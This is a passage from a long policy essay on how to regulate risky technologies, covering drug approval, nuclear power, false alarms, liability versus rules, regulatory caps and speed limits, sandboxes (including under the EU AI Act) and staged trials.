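That choice is also the main weakness of his method, because sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. Doctors choose the drug and somebody else pays for it, and a patient who would have recovered anyway may credit the drug. The FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed products that had gone on sale before the 1962 law, and by 1984 they had judged 1,051 out of 3,443 ineffective. This finding is partly compatible with Peltzman's, because he studied new chemicals and many of the rejected products were combinations of older ones.

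Some of Peltzman's own evidence also suggests that quality improved. He classified drugs by the American Medical Association's evaluations, deliberately counting doubtful cases against them. Of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62, 16 (20 per cent) were either of unproven value or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10 per cent) introduced in 1964–70. He answered that the difference was not statistically conclusive, and that waste took up roughly the same fraction of the drugs' total value in both periods. Evidence from hospitals, which should have been expert buyers, supports him. They adopted the new drugs of 1960–62 more slowly than ordinary doctors did, but after four years they were buying them almost as enthusiastically.

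It is also hard to say how much of the decline the law caused. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though less so, and the United States would therefore probably have had fewer new drugs even without the law. Still, the law seems to have caused a large part of the decline. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

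Peltzman acknowledged that his method did not suit unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, which matter most in an argument about thalidomide. He reported that a larger study of his, which included such drugs, found a greater net loss.

More recent research suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one. Regulators usually accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. The paper found that the best limit for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, was between 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the usual limit.

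*Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, examines two recent cases of faster approval. After 2017, lower barriers for generic drugs (copies of drugs whose patents have expired) led to more competitors and lower prices, but somewhat less innovation. In 2020, rapid approval of Covid vaccines had net benefits that Mulligan calls unprecedented. Vaccines in a pandemic are an unusually favourable case for fast approval, because so many people die during a delay of a few months and a large trial produces results quickly.

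Faster approval has also let weak drugs through. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for at least five years after the FDA approved them early on preliminary evidence. Later trials showed that only 20 of these uses helped patients live longer or better. Even the full process misses some dangers. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004, according to Graham and colleagues (2005). Few of those patients could have known that Vioxx was responsible.

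### Nuclear power and what replaces it

Hannah Ritchie of the research website Our World in Data has compared energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Coal causes about 24.6 deaths, nearly all from air pollution, and nuclear power causes about 0.03. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Most of the Fukushima deaths came from the stress of the evacuation, not from radiation.

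The comparison depends on assumptions. The coal figure comes from European plants, and modern filters can reduce it considerably. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from a few hundred to many thousands, and a 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament put them at 30,000 to 60,000. But the world's reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would raise the nuclear figure only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, one-fortieth of the coal figure.

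Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict how much each power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of this was the cost of deaths from air pollution. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, an article from the industry outlet World Nuclear News, put these deaths at 1,100 a year.

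Those figures come from an early draft. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), reduces the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution, so 1,100 deaths may be too high. The estimate also depends on what would have happened without the phase-out. German coal output stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017 while wind and solar power grew quickly, so the extra deaths are those Germany would have avoided if the new wind and solar power had replaced coal instead of nuclear power. If voters would not have paid for so much wind and solar power without the phase-out, the number of extra deaths is smaller.

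Closing reactors also removed some risk of an accident. If the closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, they caused at least 110 for each closed reactor. For the closures to prevent as many deaths as they caused, an accident that killed 60,000 people would have to happen about once in every 550 years of running one reactor. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two major releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Including the cost of contaminated land makes little difference. If an accident cost $200 billion, about what Japan expected in 2016 to spend on Fukushima, and happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the average cost for ten reactors would be $200 million a year. Even if coal's true death toll were a quarter of the draft's figure, the closures would probably have caused more deaths than they prevented.

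Regulation can have the same effect as a closure if it makes new reactors too expensive to build. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that "soft" costs, such as engineering and worker supervision, caused over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in if the reactor fails, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

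No one can neatly separate regulation's share of the rise in costs, because inspections and rule changes during construction also add supervision and leave workers idle. But regulation can't explain the whole pattern. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors but built the same few designs repeatedly. American demand for new reactors had also weakened before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hansen and Tickner note that by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun, as inflation raised the cost of borrowing and demand for electricity slowed. Stricter rules made American reactors more expensive, but deregulation alone probably wouldn't make them cheap.

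### How common are false alarms?

Most chapters of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describe dangers that governments ignored. In their chapter, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, regulating a danger that did not exist. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the danger was not there. Four of the 88 met this test. Counting the entries in their list gives the following totals.

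| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Removing one danger would have created another | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

The four confirmed cases have little in common, and only two involved restricting a product or technology. In 1977 the US government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The FDA was also slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills bacteria. The third case was the government's 1976 plan to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, which caused roughly one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 of them. In the fourth, the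 Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a fungus destroyed the crop again, which it did not.

The swine flu decision could have done less harm. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials thought distributing it would then take too long. They had some reason to worry, since every new flu strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic.

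Hansen and Tickner searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and took most of their cases from a few books by critics of regulation. They therefore tested the critics' examples, not a representative sample of regulations, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong. Their list could not include a false alarm that nobody had complained about. Their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers has the same problem, because the missed dangers were also hand-picked, by the agency's editors.

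Hansen and Tickner's definition also keeps the number of false alarms low because, as Wildavsky pointed out, it is very hard to show that something is harmless. They report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had found only one substance that was probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could reach 36. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had already published the analysis in a journal, as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and it drew an immediate reply there. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to test precaution against evidence but said that the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". The list partly supports him, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as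 a real risk.

A more basic limitation is that a restriction can do more harm than good even when the danger is real. Hansen and Tickner do not count opposition to nuclear power as a false alarm, because accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers and reactors are expensive. But high costs are a reason for investors to stay away, not evidence that a safety restriction was right, and the deaths from coal have to be counted against the restrictions. The study does show that critics of precaution are often careless with their examples, which include acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. It provides much less evidence on whether precautionary rules have done more good than harm.

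### Does lost wealth cost lives?

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky (1988) also defended trial and error by arguing that richer people are healthier, because they can afford better food, housing and medical care. A rule that makes people poorer may therefore kill some of them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute attributes to him the test that a safety rule should save more people than it kills, and claims that many of the more expensive American rules fail it.

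Economists have tried to calculate how large a financial loss causes one extra death. Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi (1999) put it at about $15 million, and Broughel and Viscusi (2021) at about $109 million. By these estimates, a rule that cost a billion dollars a year would cause about 67 or nine deaths a year, ignoring inflation between the two studies. Some expensive rules would therefore cause more deaths than they prevent on the earlier estimate, but almost no rule that clearly saves lives would do so on the later one.

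The main difficulty is showing that wealth itself improves health. Sick people earn less, and education may improve both health and income. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by studying Swedish lottery players, whose winnings depended on luck. They found no evidence that winning reduced deaths among adults, and could rule out an effect even one-sixth as large as the usual gap in death rates between richer and poorer people would suggest. In the short term, lower incomes can coincide with fewer deaths. Ruhm (2000) found that American death rates fell by about half a per cent when unemployment rose by one percentage point, partly because fewer people died on the roads.

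These findings come from rich countries, and Sweden also provides public healthcare. The claim is much more plausible for poor countries, where extra income may pay for clean water or a first clinic, and for decades of growth, which also pays for research. Some of the money companies spend complying with a rule becomes other people's wages, so society does not lose all of it. Wildavsky was probably right that a policy that held back growth for a generation would lead to deaths, but his claim is a poor basis for estimating how many deaths a single regulation causes in a rich country. Deaths with a traceable cause, such as those from coal smoke, make a stronger argument.

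### Estimating both costs

A report by the US National Academies describes a method from the economist Talbot Page, which needs the cost of each kind of mistake and the probability of each. If *p* is the probability that a technology is harmful, A is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed danger, restricting it has the lower expected cost when

p > A/(A + M)

If the loss from a missed danger would be 99 times the loss from a false alarm, restriction is justified once the probability of harm exceeds 1 per cent. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1 and damage of 5, the loss is 1 from a false alarm and 4 from a missed danger, which gives the same limit of 0.20. The National Academies add that real cases are seldom yes or no, since a substance can be more or less dangerous. A regulator can still use the method in five steps.

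1. Describe the restriction, and find out what people would use instead. The alternative to a reactor may be coal, and the alternative to a new drug may be no treatment.
2. Estimate what people would lose each year if the technology is in fact safe, and multiply by the length of the delay. Countries that already allow the technology are a good source of evidence, as Britain was for drugs.
3. Estimate the harm if the technology is dangerous, including all the harm done before anyone notices it and stops it.
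4. Give the probability of danger as a range, and check whether the decision changes within that range.
5. Apply the same standard of evidence to both sides, and count a death from delay as much as a death from the product.

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe, and an extra trial would delay it by two years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the drug has a hidden defect, and the trial would find four out of five such defects. The delay would lead to 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 expected deaths. The trial is worthwhile only if a defect would kill more than 1,800/(0.1 × 0.8) = 22,500 people before anyone withdrew the drug. A defect that caused a rare and obvious injury would be unlikely to kill that many, but one whose effects looked like ordinary heart disease might.

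The third step is hardest when the worst outcome has never happened. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, people can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n* per trial. Suppose no reactor has had an accident of a given severity in 20,000 reactor-years. That record alone is compatible with a rate of 3 per 20,000 reactor-years, or about one such accident every 15 years across the world's 440 or so reactors. Engineers believe the true rate is far lower because they understand how reactors fail. If a technology has been used for only ten years without a disaster, its record is compatible with a 26 per cent chance of one each year.

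Even experts who study how a disaster could happen may produce very uncertain estimates of its probability. Hansen and Tickner report that an official study in 1975 put the probability of an accident like Three Mile Island at anywhere between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 reactor-years. If the outcome is the ruin of a society, no one can check the estimate against a record, because only societies that have escaped ruin still keep records. The costs of caution, by contrast, often appear in sales figures and death rates, so they can look more certain than they are. An analyst who has no reliable probability for the worst case should report how likely that case would have to be to change the decision, instead of leaving it out of the total.

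## Choosing between liability, supervised trials, licences and bans

A regulator who has weighed the harms of both kinds of mistake still has to choose a legal instrument. The mildest option is to leave the technology to general law, the strictest is to ban it, and there are at least five others in between. These options differ in what the regulator has to know in advance and in how they fail.

Liability requires the least knowledge from the state. Steven Shavell points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) that the state doesn't have to estimate the expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs. A disclosure rule makes companies publish what they know. American factories, for example, have to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they release. Disclosure helps only if somebody can act on the information, and a company can't report a harm it never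 looked for.

Mandatory insurance means a company must find an insurer willing to bear its risk, and that insurer has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for carelessness. But insurers set prices from accident records, and every policy has a limit. American nuclear operators must each buy $500 million of cover, and after a serious accident they would all pay into a common pool. The policy and the pool together would provide about $16 billion, less than a tenth of what Japan expected to spend on Fukushima.

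A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which the regulator relaxes some rules within fixed limits of scale or time. Licensing prohibits the sale of a product until its maker has shown that it is safe enough, as with new drugs, so the regulator has to know what evidence would be enough. A moratorium stops an activity temporarily, and a ban stops it indefinitely. Both can require less technical knowledge than licensing. For instance, a government could ban the creation of mirror bacteria without knowing how to make them safe.

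| Instrument | What the regulator must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| General law and liability | Almost nothing in advance, but courts must be able to trace the harm | The injurer cannot pay, or nobody sues |
| Disclosure | Which facts matter, and whether the reports are true | Nobody uses the information, or the company never ran the right test |
| Mandatory insurance | How large a loss the policy should cover | Insurers cannot price a harm without precedent, or the loss exceeds the cover |
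| Sandbox | How large a trial can grow before a mistake would spread | The trial is too small or too short to reveal the harm |
| Licence before release | What evidence would show that the product is safe enough | Useful products wait, or the tests miss a hidden harm |
| Moratorium | What people could learn during the pause, and when it should end | Nobody does the research, or the pause continues by default |
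| Ban | That the harm outweighs every use the ban covers | It stops useful work, or the activity moves abroad or into secret |

The order is approximate, because a licence that nobody can obtain is a ban in practice. Regulators can also combine instruments. For example, a company may need a licence to sell a drug and still be liable to patients the drug injures.

### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, sets out four conditions for choosing between liability after harm and rules before it.

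1. *Who knows more about the risk?* If companies know more than the regulator, liability works better, because it lets them choose their own precautions. If the regulator knows more, rules work better.
2. *Could the injurer pay?* A company that could do more harm than it is worth has too little to lose from a lawsuit.
3. *Would anyone sue?* Victims may not sue if the harm is thinly spread or hard to trace.
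4. *What would each system cost to run?* Courts have work to do only after an accident, while a regulator also has to inspect companies that would never have hurt anyone.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the first three conditions into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which leaves it with a probability p(x) of causing an accident that does harm h. Society wants to keep the total of x + p(x)h as low as possible. But a company that faces only liability minimises

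x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the company owns. It therefore takes as much care as if the harm were only q × min(h, y). If a company worth $5 billion could do $200 billion of damage, and victims would sue with a probability of 80 per cent, it takes the care appropriate to a harm of $4 billion, one-fiftieth of the true figure.

Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions, and the more dangerous ones spend too little.

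Suppose a company that spends x million on care has a 1/(1 + x) chance of an accident. An accident would do 16 million of harm at half the companies and 64 million at the other half. Ideally, the first group would spend 3 million each and the second 7 million each, so the average cost of care plus expected harm would be 11 million per company. The best single standard would require every company to spend about 5.3 million, which raises the average to 11.65 million. If there is no standard and half the victims sue, the average is 11.73 million.

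Combining a standard with liability does better than either alone. With a standard of 3 million and the same chance of a lawsuit, the low-risk companies spend the right amount and the high-risk ones choose to spend about 4.7 million, so the average falls to 11.49 million. The standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the high-risk companies spend more than the minimum. But if only a quarter of victims sued, the threat would be too weak to help, and the regulator would do best to return to the standard of 5.3 million for everyone.

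Faulty toasters meet the conditions for liability to work well. The manufacturer knows the design and receives the complaints. A fire usually damages a kitchen or, at worst, destroys a house, and the manufacturer or its insurer can pay for either. The owner can often tell what started the fire and has a reason to sue. Most toasters never catch fire, so the courts have few cases to handle. Liability works less well against a foreign seller whom no court can reach, which is one reason to have basic electrical standards too.

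For engineered pathogens, the conditions mostly favour setting rules in advance. No laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and victims might never prove where it began, as the long dispute over the origin of Covid-19 suggests. Few laboratories can do such work, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with one outbreak. The condition about knowledge is less clear. Scientists know their own procedures best, but each laboratory has few accidents, and an agency could collect reports from all of them. A regulator would need scientists' help to write the rules, but compliance should be mandatory.

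Shavell concluded that existing law broadly fits his conditions. Courts deal with most ordinary accidents, while regulators directly restrict serious hazards to health and the environment. The fit is some evidence that the conditions are sensible, but it doesn't show whether any particular rule is too lenient or too strict.

### The case for existing law, and its limits

Some legal scholars would rely on general law even for powerful new technologies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that societies repeatedly marvel at an invention, then fear it, and then legislate. The resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and go out of date, partly because agencies must follow slow procedures to change them. In his view, existing law is mostly sufficient. People who cause harm have to pay for it, contracts bind those who sign them, and fraud is a crime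 whatever the tools. Judges can apply these principles to a new technology case by case, once the facts are known, so they don't have to predict its future.

Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible. His argument is strong for technologies whose mistakes are survivable and easy to trace, as with many of his examples, including comic books, radio and video games. The argument is weaker for the exceptions in the split approach, because judges learn from cases, and cases usually begin with an injured person who can identify who harmed them. A child harmed by leaded petrol would have had to show both that lead had lowered her intelligence and whose lead it was.

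The most serious objection to liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that killing a million people would bankrupt an AI system's developer and exceed any plausible insurance, and that human extinction would leave nobody to sue. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Shavell's formula implies that a developer worth $100 billion would take at most the care appropriate to one-hundredth of that harm. The article proposes that courts treat advanced AI like dynamite or wild animals, whose owners must pay for the harm these cause even if the owners were careful. This would make lawsuits easier to win, but the developer would have no more money to pay damages.

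Even so, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be central to governing advanced AI, because it makes developers bear risks that they now impose on other people. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have written proper rules. The two sides disagree mostly about whether lawyers can get around the problem of payment.

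*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes making developers pay for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller, related harm, courts would add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation. Suppose a developer runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 risk of a related minor accident. If courts charged an extra $10 billion for the minor accident, the developer's expected punitive payment would equal the expected loss from the disaster.

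The arithmetic works only if the developer can pay $10 billion and a smaller warning would probably come before the disaster (the sixth test for learning from mistakes). The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, so liability would lose the advantage Shavell saw in it, that the state need not calculate the expected harm.

An article from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay, modelled on American schemes in which insurers cover a failed competitor's policies. Each company would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but it could do little to improve it without access to their secrets. A careful company might also have to pay for a careless one's mistakes, and the worst disasters could exceed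 what the whole industry could pay. Joint liability raises y in Shavell's formula, which helps most when the damages would bankrupt one company but the industry could pay them together.

### A free trial up to a fixed cap

If liability is too weak, a regulator might tax a dangerous technology and let the developer decide how far to take it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that this can go very badly when the developer knows more than the regulator.

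In one model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of which is more likely. The developer chooses how far to scale the technology up and cannot scale it back down. While scaling up, the developer learns about the dangers, but the regulator sees neither what it has learned nor how reliable the evidence is. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, because it bears less of the harm or receives more of the gain. The regulator looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer might learn.

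The answer is a fixed fee, free experimentation up to a hard cap, and nothing beyond it. The reasoning has four steps.

1. The regulator sets the fee equal to what the developer would expect to gain by going straight to the cap without learning anything. The developer is then just willing to take part. Information can only make taking part more attractive, so it will still join if it learns something on the way.
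2. Below the cap, going further costs nothing extra, so the fee does not affect when the developer stops. If it finds bad news and wants to stop, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too.
3. If the developer wants to go beyond the cap, its evidence might be good enough to convince both of them, or only good enough to convince the developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the latter *weak optimism*. No schedule of charges can reliably tell these cases apart, so the cap stops the developer in both.
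4. The worst that can happen is that the developer learns nothing and stops at the cap. The regulator accepted that outcome when it chose the cap, so it cannot do worse.

A version of one of their examples shows the difference from a tax. For each unit of scale, the developer gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. The public gains or loses the same amount, but a harmful technology also causes it extra damage of 0.01 times the square of the scale. Both sides initially think the technology has a 60 per cent chance of being beneficial. The best policy is then a cap of 50 units and a fee of 10, which guarantees the public an expected value of at least 10.

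Suppose instead that the regulator charges a tax of 0.5 per unit. The developer will expand only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the technology is beneficial. It runs a small early trial that would have a five-in-eight chance of causing a visible accident if the technology were harmful. No accident happens, so its confidence rises to 80 per cent and it expands as far as it can. At a scale of 1,000 units, the public's expected loss is 900, even after counting 500 in tax. At 10,000 units, it is 189,000.

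The developer has reasoned correctly from the quiet trial. Its confidence is false only in that 80 per cent is enough for a company that bears part of the harm, but too little for the public, which bears all of it. A higher tax raises the confidence the developer needs, but a long enough run of good luck could still produce it. A tax above 1 would prevent expansion, but it would also stop a technology that everyone knew to be beneficial. Expansion after a lucky run is a particular danger when harm comes as rare disasters, because each month without one makes the developer a little more confident.

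The result does not rule out every tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a charge that rises steeply enough with scale works much like a cap. They also show that a cap and a fee remain the best guarantee if the regulator is unsure of the developer's profits, or if the developer must pay for its information. Making the developer pay for actual harm would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the harm may appear too late and the developer can pay only so much.

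A permanent cap of 50 provides the guarantee, but it gives up 95 per cent of the benefit if the technology in the example is beneficial and could grow to 1,000 units. Maximin has the same weakness. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore treat a fixed cap as a rule for the short run, before the regulator has learned anything. As the regulator learns, it should move the cap, but only in response to its own evidence and never because the developer has become more confident. This makes the regulator's technical expertise valuable, since an agency that cannot learn for itself has no good reason to raise the cap.

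### A limit on speed

A fixed cap does not limit how fast a developer may reach it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (latest version June 2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that people can learn by waiting as well as by doing. As in their earlier model, scaling up cannot be undone, and some side effects may appear only after both enough use and enough time.

The best policy is now a limit on how far the technology may grow by each date. The regulator sets this limit at the growth path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The developer may not exceed the limit, and pays nothing while it stays below it. As evidence arrives, the regulator changes the limit for later dates, though it cannot reverse growth that has already happened.

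If a developer goes more slowly than the limit allows, it does so because it expects to learn something worth waiting for. The public has more to lose from a mistake, so it has at least as much reason to wait. The regulator is therefore never worse off, on average, than if it had run the technology itself. This holds whatever the developer learns, and for any developer that gives more weight to gains or less to harms than the public does.

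Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, only an adaptive speed limit is *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator would still want to carry it out at every later date, whatever had happened by then. Many threats are not time-consistent. Suppose a regulator announces that it will close any service that reaches a million users without a safety report. Once a million people depend on a service, closing it would hurt them, so the regulator may prefer to let it continue. A company that expects this can ignore the threat.

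A policy can fail in two other ways. A developer might stop or continue only to influence the rules it will face later. Or the regulator might adopt a rule to guard against a possibility it later excludes, and then have no reason to keep the rule. An adaptive speed limit only requires the regulator to do what it thinks best on the current evidence, so the regulator doesn't need to commit itself in advance.

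The proof assumes that the developer knows everything the regulator knows, that growth is irreversible, and that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. It also assumes a single developer. If ten companies each stayed within a limit meant for one, total use could be ten times too high. A company under a limit might also lose its market to a foreign rival that had none. In the proof, as in the models of trying and waiting, the best policy is the one with the best average result.

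Going slowly also gives people time to develop protections such as vaccines or safety methods. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit is still best when a harmful technology can become safe over time, provided the regulator accounts for this when choosing the path.

They are more cautious about applying their result to AI today. They think the 2023 letter calling for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. What people learned is a good reason, but the absence of significant harm is the kind of evidence that produces weak optimism in their own model. It can justify raising a limit but is a poor argument for having none. They leave open where to set the limit, who should decide, and how to enforce it.

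### What sandboxes have achieved

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the fixed cap to a regulatory sandbox. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first sandbox in 2015 for *fintechs*, companies that offer financial services based on new technology. More than 50 countries have copied it.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs supervised trials in its regulatory sandbox. To enter, a company has to offer something genuinely new that would benefit British consumers, show that it needs the FCA's help, and present a test plan with safeguards for customers. The FCA assigns it a case officer and lets it try the product on a limited number of customers for six months. The company then submits a report and often applies for permanent authorisation. The FCA accepted 118 companies in the first five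 rounds, between November 2016 and April 2019.

In the two years after entering a regulatory sandbox, companies raised about 15 per cent (roughly $700,000) more capital than companies that entered later. Their chance of raising any capital rose by half. A comparison with similar companies that never entered gave almost the same result. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues add that companies that entered were also more likely to survive and obtained substantially more patents.

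Investors responded most in the first six months after entry, and the effect had faded by the end of the year, so they seem to have treated acceptance as a stamp of approval without waiting for the trial to show how good the company was. Chief executives with a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the others benefited from the case officer's advice.

These results cover only the companies. The 2020 version says it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability, and neither version tests whether the FCA found dangers it would otherwise have missed. The study is good evidence that a sandbox can encourage investment, but for the split approach it matters more whether the trials reveal dangers. A stamp of approval that investors value before the trial has produced any results could even mislead customers.

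The FCA's sandbox also differs from the one in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory. Their fee would take all the profit a company expected at the outset, whereas the FCA gives companies free help. Their cap holds until the regulator learns more, but the FCA's trial ends on a fixed date, when companies can seek permission to expand. After that, the FCA's ordinary licensing protects the public.

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox, alone or with other states. Companies test an AI system there for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The authorities will not fine a company that follows the plan in good faith, but they can halt the test, and the company remains liable for any damage to other people.

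The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but governments appear to have gained another year under amendments that took effect that July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Since the sandboxes are partly meant to teach companies how to meet those duties, companies now have less reason to join one soon. Spain started early and chose 12 projects for a trial sandbox in 2025. It will be some time before anyone can measure the sandboxes' effects across Europe the way Cornelli and colleagues did in Britain.

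Trial results are harder to interpret because the companies most likely to get in have careful test plans and good safeguards, and are probably safer than the companies that will sell similar products later. Cornelli and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing companies that entered at different times. This helps to isolate the effect of entry on funding, but it does not show how a careless company would have treated its customers. A regulator could choose by lottery among the applicants who meet its minimum standards, which would give a fairer comparison and leave less room for favouritism.

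Another risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Dickinson argues that a large technology company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it, so the companies end up shaping the rules. In a sandbox, a case officer spends months helping a company succeed, which brings officials and companies even closer. The FCA also set up its sandbox partly to attract investment, and an agency that wants an industry to grow may be slow to report a dangerous product.

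The British scheme helped small and young companies most, which is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that sandboxes mainly favour established companies. But officials can also become too attached to a small company they have helped. Regulators can reduce this danger by having one team advise companies and another decide whether they can expand, and by publishing reports of failed trials as well as successful ones.

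## Running trials in stages and revising the rules

A cap or a licence limits how far a trial can go, but someone still has to plan the trial so that each failure stays small, and decide in advance how to respond to the results.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988, first published in 1986), Morone and Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite so many warnings. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, damage to the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, and recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. They had expected to find government bungling but instead found "a surprisingly intelligent process".

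At their best, regulators first protected against the worst outcome, and leaned towards caution when they did not know how bad it could be. They then deliberately tested the danger and concentrated on the risks that mattered most. As they learned from tests and experience, they tightened or loosened the original precautions.

None of the five cases followed this course completely, though recombinant DNA came closest. For decades, American companies sold chemicals freely and the government dealt with the harm afterwards. It began to screen new chemicals before sale only in the 1970s. Early nuclear regulators relied on containment buildings strong enough to withstand the worst credible accident. By the late 1960s, reactors had become too large for anyone to guarantee containment, so regulators tried to prevent every serious malfunction, and their rules kept growing. The government banned CFCs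 in aerosols because of a theory about the ozone layer, but let companies keep using them in refrigerators. On the greenhouse effect, it only paid for research.

Morone and Woodhouse concluded that when a technology is unsuited to trial and error, regulators should try to change the conditions that make it so. If a mistake could be too large, they can limit the damage it could do. If the cause of a result would be unclear, they can run a pilot that controls for other causes. If results would come too slowly, they can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium for the atomic bomb.

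The good record that prompted Morone and Woodhouse's book is less reassuring than it looks, so the book is more useful for its method than as proof that the method has worked. Morone and Woodhouse counted a threat as severe if it could kill thousands of people a year, and they reported estimates that chemicals and pollution caused 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer in 1985, so these estimates imply roughly 18,000 to 46,000 deaths a year. Nobody called that a catastrophe, because the deaths were scattered and hard to trace.

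### Stages in a drug trial

Drug companies run the most familiar staged trials. After testing a drug on cells and animals, they give it to people in phases.

| Phase | Usual number of people | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | Find a safe dose and see how the body handles the drug |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and look for common side effects |
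| 3 | About 300–3,000 patients | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and look for less common side effects |
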